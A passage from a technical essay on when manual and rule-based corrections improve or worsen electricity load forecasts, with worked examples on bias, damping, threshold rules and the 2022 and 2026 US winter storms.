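More data would solve the problem if the bias were constant. In Germany the mean error was 1,555 MW in 2016, 447 MW in 2017, 299 MW in 2018 and 1,223 MW in 2019. Averaging all the errors of 2016 would have given a fairly precise estimate of that year's bias. But 1,555 MW was more than twice the bias in 2017, so adding it to every forecast that year would have raised the RMSE from about 1,803 to 2,069 MW. Correcting by the previous year's mean error would have lowered the MSE by about 1% in 2018 and 11% in 2019.

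A shift equal to the old bias does harm once the bias has shrunk by more than half or changed sign. Blanc's formula for the critical change gives the same limit when a constant bias is the only systematic error. If the bias has grown, the old shift still helps but removes only part of it.

The obvious remedy is to give recent errors more weight, as Goodwin (1997) proposed in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*. However, this discards some of the information in older errors. If each day's error gets 80% of the weight of the day after it, the whole history is never equivalent to more than nine independent errors, however many years it covers. With a bias of 200 MW and a random error of 600 MW, the correction then does no better than leaving the forecast alone. At 90%, the limit rises to 19 errors, and the correction helps a little.

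*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* tested shifting published day-ahead forecasts for seven European zones by a running mean of their past errors. The shift lowered the MSE in six zones, by more than 70% in Hungary, where the forecast was weakest. The average change over all seven was −18.1%. In Denmark, which already had the most accurate forecast, it raised the MSE by 23.4%. The results fit the formula well, because a good forecast leaves little bias to remove, while estimating that bias still adds error.

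### Corrections that vary from case to case

A forecaster working by judgement doesn't add the same number every day. The correction A might be +500 MW one evening and −400 MW another. Averaging the single-case rule over many cases, with E[ ] for the average, gives

E[(e − A)²] = E[e²] − 2E[eA] + E[A²].

The corrections lower the MSE only if E[eA] exceeds half of E[A²]. E[eA] is large when big corrections coincide with big errors in the same direction, and E[A²] depends only on how large the corrections are. Corrections in the right direction can therefore still fail to lower the MSE, as an invented example of four evenings shows.

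| Evening | Error of base forecast (MW) | Correction (MW) | Error after full correction (MW) | Error after 40% of it (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +400 | +500 | −100 | +200 |
| 2 | +300 | +1,000 | −700 | −100 |
| 3 | −500 | −400 | −100 | −340 |
| 4 | +150 | +800 | −650 | −170 |
| RMSE | 361 | | 483 | 221 |

This forecaster corrected in the right direction every time but still raised the RMSE by a third, because two of the corrections were more than twice the size of the error. Applying only 40% of each correction brings the RMSE substantially below that of the uncorrected forecast.

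The 40% is a damping factor, the fraction w of each correction that goes into the final forecast. The MSE is lowest at

w = E[eA] / E[A²].

From a log, w is calculated by multiplying each correction by the error of the base forecast, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared corrections. For the four evenings, this is 820,000 divided by 2,050,000, or 0.4. Applying the corrections in full lowers the squared error only if w is above one half. If w is between zero and one half, the corrections contain real information but are too large. Applying them in full would increase the squared error, while multiplying them by w first would reduce it.

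Adding the last observed error to the next forecast follows the same rule. Here w is the correlation ρ between the two errors, so adding the last error in full lowers the MSE only if ρ is above one half. If ρ is 0.9 from one hour to the next, this correction cuts the MSE by 80%. But if the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 each hour, it falls to about 0.08 after 24 hours, and adding the full error from the same hour yesterday would raise the MSE by 84%. Simulations in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) likewise show that correcting by past errors helps only when those errors persist enough.

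Many real load errors have a daily or weekly pattern, so they don't fade steadily. Möbius and colleagues modelled both this pattern and the errors' persistence, and lowered the MSE of the day-ahead German load forecast by 26%, nearly twice the reduction that removing the overall bias could have achieved.

Damping also helps when a constant shift is estimated from too little data. For a shift based on n past errors, the formula becomes w = b² / (b² + σ²/n), the factor that Jewson and Hawkins derive. With nine errors in the earlier example, w is one half. Halving the estimated shift lowers the RMSE from 632 to about 616 MW, whereas applying the full shift leaves it unchanged.

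However, w is itself an estimate. I did not account for this in the table above, where the 40% comes from the same four evenings whose forecasts it improves.

The same 40% would probably do less well on new evenings. A follow-up paper, *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator* (2009), warns that an estimated factor is likely to perform significantly worse than the ideal one. Jewson and Hawkins expect damping to be most useful when the factor is near one half. When the factor is close to zero or one, damping may do more harm than dropping the correction or applying it in full.

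Upward and downward corrections may need separate factors. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a study of four supply-chain companies in which downward adjustments improved accuracy more than upward ones. Using separate factors means estimating each from only part of the log, so it helps only if the difference between upward and downward corrections is large.

### Adding megawatts or scaling

Scaling replaces F with s × F. The factor that minimises squared error is

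s = E[LF] / E[F²],

the sum of load times forecast divided by the sum of squared forecasts. In the notation of the four corrections, s is 1 + λ, and a percentage correction lowers the MSE if λ has the right sign and is less than twice its best value.

Whether to add a constant to the forecast or scale it depends on what is wrong with the model. A new data centre that draws 500 MW day and night adds the same error to every hour. If the number of customers has grown by 4% since training, the error is larger when load is high. For each fault, the table shows the best shift and the best scaling factor, both fitted to a night hour and an evening hour. The last column shows the result at a later peak.

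| Fault and correction | Error at 12,000 MW forecast | Error at 20,000 MW forecast | Error at 26,000 MW forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, add 500 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centre, scale up 2.94% | +147 | −88 | −265 |
| Customer growth, add 640 MW | −160 | +160 | +400 |
| Customer growth, scale up 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong type of correction still removes most of the error at ordinary loads, so the mistake is easy to miss. It works worst at peak load, which is outside the range of the data it was based on.

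Models that learn the logarithm of load have a built-in multiplicative error. A forecast that is right on average in logarithms is too low on average in megawatts, and *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) corrects this with a factor that depends on the variance of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the correction for a large power system with typical errors of 3% is about 0.05%, or 9 MW on a load of 20,000 MW. For a small area with errors of 30%, it would be nearly 5%.

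Scaling factors go out of date, as shifts do. European grid operators report load within an hour and publish a settled figure up to three months later. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* scaled day-ahead forecasts by the ratio of settled to early figures in past years. In Italy, where the ratio was stable, this lowered the MSE against the settled load by 81.8%. In Denmark the ratio had dropped by three percentage points, so the scaling overcorrected an accurate forecast and raised its MSE by 66%.

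A regression can fit a shift and a scaling factor together, which covers both faults but adds another number to estimate. *Post-Training Corrections for Improved Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) instead tries several types of correction on past data. A person's suggestion, such as raising the highest values, has to pass the same validation as the other corrections.

### When absolute error is the measure

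All the formulas above minimise squared error. If the operator judges forecasts by mean absolute error, the best constant shift is the median error, with as many errors above it as below, instead of the mean. Raising every forecast by 1 MW improves each one that was too low by 1 MW and worsens each one that was too high by the same amount. It therefore keeps paying until the two groups are equal in number, however large the individual errors are. (If being too low costs more than being too high, the best shift is different again, but then the aim is no longer accuracy alone.)

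In the four-hour example, the errors were +200, −200, +1,100 and +100 MW, with a mean of 300 MW and a median of 150 MW. Adding 300 MW to each forecast left the mean absolute error at 400 MW, while adding 150 MW would have lowered it to 350 MW. However, the larger shift gives a lower RMSE, at 485 MW compared with 507 MW for the smaller one.

Outliers widen the gap between the mean and median error. In 2018 the German errors included one of −20,358 MW, and their mean was 299 MW, compared with a median of 396 MW. Over all four years the mean and median were almost the same, so the choice between them would hardly have mattered.

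The choice of error measure matters a great deal for rare events. If a storm has a 30% chance of lowering load by 10%, the median error is zero. Cutting the forecast by 3% minimizes the expected squared error but raises the average absolute error from 3% to 4.2% of the forecast. A forecaster judged on absolute error should therefore leave the forecast unchanged unless the storm is more likely than not.

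## Why threshold rules can create the bias they are meant to remove

A load-threshold rule raises the forecast whenever the forecast itself is high, so it lowers the squared error only if high forecasts are too low on average. After a hot summer, operators often check the hours with the highest actual load rather than the highest forecasts, find that the forecast was too low in most of them, and conclude that the model underestimates peaks. But a model with no bias at any forecast level would produce the same finding. *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* does not specify whether errors at high forecasts or errors at high loads should justify such a rule.

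### The same errors, grouped in two ways

Suppose a model's forecasts are normally distributed, with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 3,000 MW. The actual load is the forecast plus a normally distributed error that doesn't depend on the forecast and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. When the model forecasts 36,000 MW, the load averages 36,000 MW. The same holds at every other forecast level, so there is no bias to correct.

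Among the hours in which the load turned out to be 36,000 MW, some had a forecast of 35,000 MW, which was 1,000 MW too low, and others had a forecast of 37,000 MW, which was 1,000 MW too high. The two errors are equally likely overall, but the model forecasts 35,000 MW nearly four times as often as 37,000 MW because 35,000 is closer to its average. Most hours with a load of 36,000 MW therefore had a forecast that was too low, and the average forecast for all hours with that load is 35,400 MW, which is 600 MW too low.

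| Level (MW) | Average error when the forecast was at this level (MW) | Average error when the load was at this level (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0 | −600 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 33,000 | 0 | +300 |
| 36,000 | 0 | +600 |

In general, the average error in hours with load L is

(L − m) × σ² / (s² + σ²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Here the fraction is one tenth. If the random errors were twice as large, the apparent shortfall at 36,000 MW would be about 1,850 MW, still with no bias in the model.

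An operator who sees the 600 MW shortfall might add 2% to high forecasts. A forecast of 36,000 MW then becomes 36,720 MW, but the load in those hours still averages 36,000 MW. The correction creates a 720 MW bias and raises the RMSE in those hours from 1,000 to about 1,232 MW. If the rule applies to every forecast of 30,000 MW or more, the RMSE over all hours rises from 1,000 to about 1,100 MW.

An operator who checked the rule against the high-load hours that prompted it would not see the mistake. In the hours when load was 36,000 MW, the rule lowers the RMSE from about 1,122 to 974 MW, so the operator would probably keep it.

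### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how a forecaster can do well by always predicting extremes if people judge forecasts only after extreme events. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the paper compares the best possible forecast with one that adds a constant 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all cases, the exaggerated forecast had a mean absolute error of 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the best possible forecast. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

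Load forecasts for a whole power system are much less prone to this problem. Randomness accounted for two thirds of the variation in outcomes in that simulation, compared with a tenth in the 30,000 MW example, and Lerch and colleagues found that the best forecast scores best even on extreme outcomes when randomness is small enough. Raising a system forecast by 2.5 standard deviations would not make it look good. But a moderate exaggeration still improves the score, since adding any constant amount below 1,200 MW to the forecast lowers the squared error in the hours with a load of 36,000 MW.

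The problem should be worse for small areas, where load is harder to predict. In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) made day-ahead forecasts for 115 Swiss postcode areas and for 387 substations and 485 low-voltage feeders in the UK. They scored high-demand periods separately, counting a half-hour as high-demand if actual demand reached 80% of a near-maximum level from the previous two weeks.

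Two of the models Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, give a range of percentiles for each half-hour instead of a single figure. The researchers used the 65th or 70th percentile as the forecast, not the median. For substations, the 65th percentile from Chronos-2 had a 6.8% lower error over all periods than the best competing model, while the 70th only matched that model. They chose the 70th because it lowered the error in high-demand periods by a further 7.0%. Some of that gain would appear even if the median were unbiased at every level, because they picked those periods by actual demand. The upward shift also complicates their comparison with tree-based models, whose forecasts were not shifted. An operator worried about overloaded cables might still want the higher figure as a safety margin rather than as a forecast.

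Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, also chose their extreme events by outcome, flagging hours when the observed Texas load was unusually far from its median over a one-month window. They call this an unbiased assessment because the flags weren't used in training. That keeps test data out of the model, but a model that exaggerated its extremes would also score well on the flagged hours. Their combined model had a 20.7% lower percentage error on these hours than its stronger component. This may be a real improvement, but this test alone can't establish that.

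*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) selects heat waves by temperature rather than by load. It defines a heat wave as at least three consecutive days with a maximum temperature above the 95th percentile for that calendar month. Temperature is a better basis for selection, but measured temperature has a similar problem, which matters for weather-triggered rules.

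### Regressing load on the forecast

The remedy is to group the hours by what the forecaster knew beforehand. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains why with supermarket sales. For items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast was above zero, because expected sales can't be negative. Those forecasts were therefore all too high, however good the forecasting system. Tichy recommends grouping cases by predicted value and comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome. Narrower groups show more detail but contain fewer cases.

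A regression does the same job without groups. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit the line

L = α + β × F + v,

where v is the part of the load that the line doesn't explain. They put the forecast on the right because it is the predictor and is available first. If α is zero and β is one, no straight-line correction can lower the squared error. Otherwise the fitted line is itself the correction. The MSE splits into three parts:

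MSE = (mean error)² + (1 − β)² × s² + variance of v.

A constant shift removes the first part. Stretching or shrinking the forecasts around their mean removes the second, and neither helps with the third.

Suppose the forecasts are right on average. If β, the slope from regressing actual values on forecasts, is above one, high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. If β is below one, high forecasts tend to be too high, and a rule that raises them makes them worse. Mincer and Zarnowitz tested several sets of US economic forecasts from 1953 to 1963 and found a slope below one in every set. In one set of only 11 forecasts of national output, slope error accounted for 54.8% of the mean squared error. But they warn that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some slope error in a small sample.

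Regressing the forecast on the load, instead of the load on the forecast, repeats the original mistake. In the 30,000 MW example, this gives a slope of 0.9. An analyst might conclude that the model captures only 90% of the swings in load, and stretch the forecasts to compensate. This would raise a forecast of 36,000 MW to 36,667 MW, although the right correction is zero.

The average forecast error in high-load hours can't distinguish a good model from one whose forecasts stay too close to the mean. A second model could have forecasts with the same mean and spread, but a β of 1.1 and random errors of only about 330 MW. When it forecasts 36,000 MW, the load averages 36,600 MW, so it does need a correction of 600 MW. But in hours when the actual load is 36,000 MW, its forecasts average 600 MW too low, the same as those of the model that needs no correction.

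A straight line can miss a fault that begins only above some level. To look for one, the forecaster can regress the error on the continuous rule described earlier:

e = α + k × max(0, F − θ).

If k is clearly positive, forecasts above θ are too low by an amount that grows as the forecast rises, and the value of k gives the size of the correction. If k is not clearly different from zero, the data don't support the rule. Errors in neighbouring hours are similar, so the uncertainty in k has to be based on the number of separate days, not hours.

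### Models that flatten at the extremes

Some models forecast too low in extreme heat, most clearly because of how decision trees work. A decision tree divides the training hours into groups using yes-or-no questions and forecasts the average load of the group. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives the example of a tree that forecasts 6 GW if the temperature is above 30°C, the time is 10 a.m. and the day is a Wednesday. That tree gives the same forecast at 31°C and at 41°C.

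A random forest averages many such trees, so its forecasts always stay within the range of loads in its training data, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. In simulations with inputs well beyond the training range, *Progression* (2024) found that a standard random forest did worst of four methods in every scenario. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost uses, adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, but its forecast also stays constant beyond the last split. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which uses XGBoost to forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, warns that such models tend to under-predict the rarest and most extreme events.

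Suppose load rises by 1,000 MW per degree, and that a tree's hottest group contains the training hours from 36 to 40°C, with an average temperature of 37°C and an average load of 24,000 MW. The tree forecasts 24,000 MW for every hour above 36°C. This forecast is nearly 1,000 MW too high just above 36°C, correct at 37°C, 3,000 MW too low at 40°C and 5,000 MW too low at 42°C.

A load-threshold rule can't fix this, because the forecast is 24,000 MW in all four cases. Adding a fixed percentage above 36°C wouldn't do much better, because the correction has to grow by 1,000 MW for every degree above 37°C. Real models average many trees and also use recent load, so they flatten less abruptly, but the same reasoning applies. It also suggests putting the threshold near the hottest temperatures in the training data, where the model runs out of examples.

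Flattening doesn't always make the forecast too low. *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) forecast the load of electricity substations from about three months of data, which for one substation ran from mid-October to early January. In one case, every percentile the model produced was too high. The paper's suggested explanation is that conditions had changed and the trees couldn't adapt. Tree models also aren't always worse at peaks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured average error relative to recent peak demand. For the Swiss postcode areas, it was the same in high-demand periods as at other times, but for the feeders it was more than 50% higher.

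Models that extrapolate can make the opposite mistake. Once every air conditioner in a region is running at full power, a hotter afternoon adds little more load. A model that continues the earlier trend will then forecast too high, and a sound rule would lower the forecast. Abubakkar and colleagues train their model to stay near a curve made of two parabolas, one for cold weather and one for warm. Above 18.5°C, with temperature T in degrees Celsius, the curve in megawatts is

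D(T) = 52.4 × T² − 864.5 × T + 35,523.9.

The curve gets steeper as the temperature rises. It gives about 69,500 MW at 35°C and about 95,600 MW at 43.1°C, the highest temperature in the data. But the highest load in the data is 85,435 MW, so the curve is at least 10,000 MW too high at that temperature. The training penalty allows a band around the curve, which may limit the resulting forecast error. Even so, someone who assumed that models always underestimate load in extreme heat and added 5% would move the forecast further from the actual load.

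A threshold rule is also sound when its author knows of a fault that begins at the threshold. Suppose several large factories have agreed to cut their consumption by 400 MW in total whenever the operator forecasts more than 35,000 MW, and the model's training data contains no examples of these cuts. Subtracting 400 MW above 35,000 MW is then correct, because the factories respond to the forecast itself. Faulty inputs can also justify a rule. If a weather supplier's temperatures are known to be two degrees too low on days above 35°C, the load forecast will be too low on those days. Correcting the temperature before it enters the model is better than scaling the load forecast, because the model already accounts for the effect of two more degrees.

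If the model errs because its training data lacks relevant examples, better data may make the rule unnecessary. The *Load Forecasting Initiative* from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, proposes using data augmentation to make training data more varied and improve forecasts during events such as the December 2022 winter storm.

### Measured temperature and forecast temperature

An operator needs to know whether forecasts run too high or too low in hot weather before using temperature as a trigger, but studies often report only the size of the errors. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, tested neural networks on California's load and found that the average absolute error rose by 24.1 MW per degree Celsius. Above 30°C, the average error was 3.4% larger. If those larger errors are as often too high as too low, scaling the forecast up won't help, and the operator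 needs more reserve instead. Heat also doesn't make forecasting harder everywhere. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the error relative to a simple benchmark fell from about 0.84 on days below 15°C to 0.48 on days above 35°C. The paper's explanation is that household heater use varies from day to day, while summer load is steadier.

A threshold rule can also apply its correction at the wrong time. Hong and Lee found that California's load most closely follows the temperature three hours earlier, because buildings take time to warm up. A rule based on the current temperature would start too early and stop in the evening while air-conditioning use was still high. Triebe and colleagues found that the temperature at which load starts to rise differs by hour of the day, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit both 4 a.m. and 4 p.m.

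Analysts usually design a threshold rule with measured temperatures, but the operator has to apply it to forecast temperatures. In the area around Chicago, each degree Fahrenheit above 75°F (24°C) adds roughly 340–480 MW to the evening peak (about 610–860 MW per degree Celsius), according to *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026). An ordinary error in the temperature forecast can therefore easily move the load forecast by 1,000 MW.

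Suppose that forecast highs in summer average 25°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, that their errors are random with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that load rises by 700 MW per degree on hot days. Suppose also that the load model responds correctly to temperature. By the same arithmetic as before, days with a measured high of 35°C had an average forecast high of 33°C, so their load forecasts were about 1,400 MW too low on average. An analyst who sorts past days by measured temperature will find this shortfall and may write a rule that adds 1,400 MW when the forecast high is 35°C. But on those days the measured high averages 35°C and the load forecast is already right on average, so the rule makes it 1,400 MW too high.

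Uncertainty about temperature causes a small but real bias where the load curve bends upward. On the Texas curve at 35°C, two extra degrees add about 5,800 MW, while two fewer remove only about 5,400 MW. If the temperature forecast is typically off by 2°C, load will on average be about 210 MW higher than the curve gives for the forecast temperature. That would justify raising the load forecast by 0.3%, far less than people tend to choose.

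Even when the load model has a real fault above a temperature threshold, a correction based on forecast temperature should increase gradually around that threshold. Suppose the model is 5% too low whenever the measured temperature is above 35°C and correct otherwise. With the same 2°C error in the temperature forecast, the chance that the measured temperature will be above 35°C depends on how far the forecast is above or below 35°C.

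| Forecast temperature | Chance that the temperature passes 35°C | Average correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31°C | 2% | 0.1% |
| 33°C | 16% | 0.8% |
| 35°C | 50% | 2.5% |
| 37°C | 84% | 4.2% |
| 39°C | 98% | 4.9% |

If a load forecast's error jumps at a certain measured temperature, it changes more gradually with forecast temperature, which is another reason to avoid rules that jump at the threshold. How gradually it changes depends on which temperature forecast the operator uses. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) compares several weather models up to five days ahead, and all of their errors grow with the length of the forecast. A correction fitted to day-ahead temperatures will therefore be wrong for a forecast four days out. To fit the rule properly, the analyst needs past temperature forecasts from the same supplier, issued equally far in advance.

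During the December 2022 storm, two grid operators had different problems that would have needed different remedies. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, had a 9% error in its peak load forecasts and told S&P Global that it lacked adequate historical data on how extreme wind chill affects load. A wind-chill rule might have helped, but the operator would have had little data for choosing the size of the correction. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, said the cold arrived "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast. A temperature rule there would have relied on the same overly mild weather forecast as the load model.

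### Searching past data for a threshold

Even an analyst who sorts the data correctly has few extreme cases to work with. If the 30,000 MW example is applied to daily peaks, each day supplies one error, and only about eight days a year have a forecast of 36,000 MW or more. A bias estimated from eight independent errors is worth correcting in full only if the true bias is larger than about 350 MW. Raising the threshold to 37,500 MW leaves about two days a year and doubles that minimum to about 700 MW. In practice these minimums are higher, because hot days come in heat waves and consecutive days often share the same error. Lowering the threshold adds days, but many of them may not have the fault.

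*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) treats forecasting extreme days as a problem of learning from very few examples. It uses a cut-off of three standard deviations, which normally distributed loads would exceed about one day a year.

Concentrating the test on the extremes doesn't make up for the lack of data. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests between a correct and an incorrect probability forecast, with about five observations expected in the extreme range. When that range was far out in the tail, a test that weighted all the data equally was much better at identifying the correct forecast than tests that gave more weight to the extremes. That result applies to forecasts that differ over their whole range, whereas a fault confined to the hottest days will still show up only on hot days.

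Searching for the best threshold makes a small sample even less reliable. Suppose an analyst examines ten conditions, such as hot afternoons, humid evenings and cold mornings, with ten independent days in each. The model has no bias in any of them, but its random errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. The average error in each condition has a standard error of about 316 MW, and the largest of the ten averages will typically be around +490 MW by chance. A rule that adds 490 MW in that condition would have improved the past forecasts, but it would raise the RMSE of future ones from 1,000 to about 1,110 MW.

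Trying ten thresholds on a single variable is less likely to produce a false pattern than trying ten unrelated conditions, because the groups overlap. Forecasts above 35,000 MW include all those above 36,000 MW, so the average errors of the two groups tend to rise and fall together. But an analyst who also searches over hours, seasons, percentages and a second weather variable can quickly try hundreds of rules, and the one that looks best will probably do so partly by luck.

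Analysts don't need to search the data for a threshold that comes from a known cause, such as the hottest temperature in the training data or the load at which factories have agreed to cut their consumption. Otherwise, they can choose the rule on one period and test it on a later one. Alfeld and Barford did this with their corrections to MISO's forecasts, choosing the method, its settings and its inputs on 2010 data and then forecasting all of 2011. They scaled the 2011 data by the highest and lowest values of 2010, since nobody could have known the extremes of 2011 in advance.

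They also tried adding the previous 24 hours of temperatures from five large cities, but this never helped. They suspect the link between weather and load was too complex for the extra data to add more information than noise. MISO's forecasts in their study ran low mostly between 1 and 4 a.m., partly because of the edits for pumped storage. This was the largest bias in the data, and an analyst who checked only the hottest and busiest hours would have missed it.

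## What operators know that the model does not

A rule fitted to past data needs many past cases, and extreme days are rare. A person who knows something specific about tomorrow may not need past cases at all. When the steelworks in the earlier example announces that its 300 MW furnace will stop, the load will be about 300 MW lower than otherwise, even if the furnace has never stopped before. This is the best argument for correcting forecasts by hand. It assumes that the operator knows about something that will affect the load, that the model lacks this information, that the operator can estimate the effect in megawatts, and that there is still time to use the corrected forecast.

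An operator's estimate can be rough, because a correction in the right direction reduces the forecast error as long as it is less than twice that error. If the load is 400 MW below the forecast, an operator who subtracts 600 MW still halves the error.

Correcting a forecast for the full effect of an event makes it worse if the forecast already includes more than half of that effect. Suppose school closures lower the load by 1,000 MW, and the forecast has already dropped by 600 MW because it follows recent load. The forecast is then 400 MW too high, and an operator who subtracts the full 1,000 MW leaves it 600 MW too low.

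### Holidays, and a comparison from France

Operators know the date of a public holiday well in advance and have plenty of time to correct the forecast, but the date can also be included in a model's inputs. The hand correction for Memorial Day was useful only because that model had no calendar data.

In work dating from 2012, Launay, Philippe and Lamarche compared the forecast used by the French electricity company EDF with their own fairly simple statistical model (*On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting*, 2018). EDF averaged two forecasts, both of which staff adjusted by hand in real time. One started from the national load and subtracted the load of other suppliers' customers, while the other added up forecasts for groups of EDF's customers. EDF's forecasts were available from January 2009, and the data ended in March 2011.

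| Days included | Statistical model, average error | EDF's final forecast, average error |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1.43% | 1.23% |
| All except holiday periods | 1.17% | 1.22% |

The holiday periods include the summer and winter breaks and the days around each public holiday. They made up about 24% of days from April 2007 to March 2011. If their share was similar in the comparison, the table implies that the average error in holiday periods was about 2.3% for the statistical model and 1.3% for EDF. On ordinary days, the statistical model was slightly more accurate.

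The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference on holidays came from EDF's staff, because it leaves out EDF's forecasts before the manual adjustments. Those adjustments could have helped a lot, done nothing or done harm. EDF also had a more detailed calendar, and one of its two forecasts took in new load data about every four hours, while the statistical model forecast a full day ahead. The statistical model had the advantage of measured temperatures, where EDF had only forecast ones, and of settled load figures, which EDF receives three weeks late.

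A model with a basic calendar needs help in holiday periods. The statistical model automatically discarded load readings that were far from its predictions, and 269 of the 307 discarded half-hours were in holiday periods. Launay and colleagues suggest entering the expected drop in load into the model at the start of a summer break. An expert has to estimate the drop, because its size depends on how the break falls in the calendar. Unlike with an override, the model can then revise the expert's figure as new load readings arrive.

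Forecasts can also be wrong on the days after a holiday. PJM's forecast for the peak on Tuesday, 20 January 2026, the day after Martin Luther King Day, was 4.07% too high. According to Smith and Kimmel, demand was lower than expected after the holiday, despite colder temperatures. The holiday comes every January, so the model should account for its after-effect, although few past examples will also include severe cold.

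### Two winter storms with opposite errors

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, most US grid operators forecast too little load. Power Magazine reports, from a review by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the reliability organisation NERC, that one operator's day-ahead forecast was as much as 11.6% too low on 23 December. Early that morning, PJM forecast 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. the next day. According to the energy economist Sotkiewicz, this was 8.62% too low, which implies an actual load of about 131,000 MW.

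Operators probably knew nothing useful that their models lacked. The cold in Texas was deeper and faster than the national weather models had forecast, and the Southwest Power Pool had little data on extreme wind chill. It told S&P Global that its models might have lowered the forecast to account for snow and ice that never came. Experience was a poor guide in PJM's region too. Temperatures there fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours on 23 December, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*.

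PJM's staff allowed for uncertainty on 23 December by calling on extra generating capacity. PJM (2023) gives a load forecast of 126,968 MW for that day and more than 155,750 MW of capacity called, about 23% more than the forecast, and describes this plan as conservative. It doesn't give a separate base forecast, so any staff adjustment to the load forecast can't be measured.

The forecasts were too high during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. On Thursday, 22 January, PJM forecast a record 147,347 MW for 8 a.m. the following Tuesday. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) defends this figure as logical. The previous winter record was about 144,000 MW, and load had since grown by about 2,000 MW. The forecast effective temperature, which allows for wind, was also 2°F lower than on the record day, which would add roughly another 2,000 MW.

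A careful forecaster doing the same sum that Thursday would have used the same temperature forecast as the model, and so might have wrongly concluded that the model was right. Actual load stayed below 140,000 MW, so the load forecast was more than 7,000 MW too high. Tuesday's effective temperature was 6°F (3.3°C) warmer than forecast, which accounts for about 6,000 MW of the error at PJM's rough rate of 1,000 MW per degree Fahrenheit. Building closures and other factors account for the remaining 1,000 MW or more.

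School and office closures are a better example of information that people have and models lack, but the news came too late to use in the forecast. PJM has to publish its day-ahead load forecast by 1 p.m., while schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak at 7 to 9 a.m. PJM also had to commit gas-fired plants by 9 a.m. on Friday for a period that ran until 10 a.m. on Tuesday, so it chose the plants for Tuesday's peak almost four days in advance. To allow for closures then, a forecaster would have had to guess which schools and offices would close.

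Even when forecasters know about closures, they struggle to estimate the effect on load. PJM receives closure information in no common format or place, and says the decisions depend on subjective local factors. It also says remote work has made closures more common, which makes older storms a less reliable guide. News that arrives at 5 a.m. can still improve the real-time forecast and avoid the need to run some fast-starting plants.

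After the first large error, PJM's forecasters had new evidence that the weather forecasts were too cold. The day-ahead forecast was 7.65% too high at Tuesday's peak and 5.41% too high at Wednesday's, but the peak error did not exceed 3% on any remaining day of January. Staff may have lowered the later forecasts, the model may have caught up with recent load, or the day-ahead weather forecasts may have improved. PJM reports only the final forecasts, which don't show how much of the improvement came from staff.

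Load during Fern was exceptionally high, though lower than forecast. According to Romero Luna, it averaged 125,573 MW over the ten days from 24 January, 5.6% more than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history. An operator who expected extraordinary demand was right, but that expectation didn't justify raising a forecast that already allowed for it.

### Customers who switch off

In Texas, the missing load during Fern came mainly from large customers. ERCOT (2026) had forecast a potential peak of about 84,500 MW, assuming that no customers cut their demand. After the storm it estimated how much they had cut:

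| Type of customer | Estimated reduction (MW) |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 4,200 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 4,100 |
| Steel | 420 |
| Data centres | 170 |
| Hydrogen and electrofuels | 75 |

Adding these reductions back gives a Monday morning peak of 84,558 MW, almost exactly the forecast. The actual peak was about 75,600 MW, so the forecast was nearly 12% too high. The close match is partly luck, because ERCOT had no figures for the demand lost when schools and businesses closed, and including it would raise the adjusted peak above the forecast.

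ERCOT's forecasters knew that customers might cut their demand, since they explicitly assumed that none would, but they did not know how large the cut would be. Cryptocurrency miners commonly shut down when electricity becomes expensive, so a model trained on past prices and mining loads could learn much of their response. The oil and gas reduction is harder to predict. PJM notes that most of the national drop in gas production during the storm was in Texas, so some of the 4,200 MW may have come from wells and pumps that the cold had stopped. Assuming no reductions is useful for worst-case planning, but it made the forecast a poor estimate of the load.

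The demand of new customers is also hard to estimate. By January 2026, ERCOT had approved 8,786 MW of large loads to start drawing power, but their individual peaks that month added up to only 3,977 MW. If a model did not account for these customers and an operator added the full approved amount, the forecast would be 4,809 MW too high even if they all peaked at once. That error is larger than the error from leaving them out. The operator would need each customer's recent consumption or its plan for the day, because the approval gives only an upper limit.

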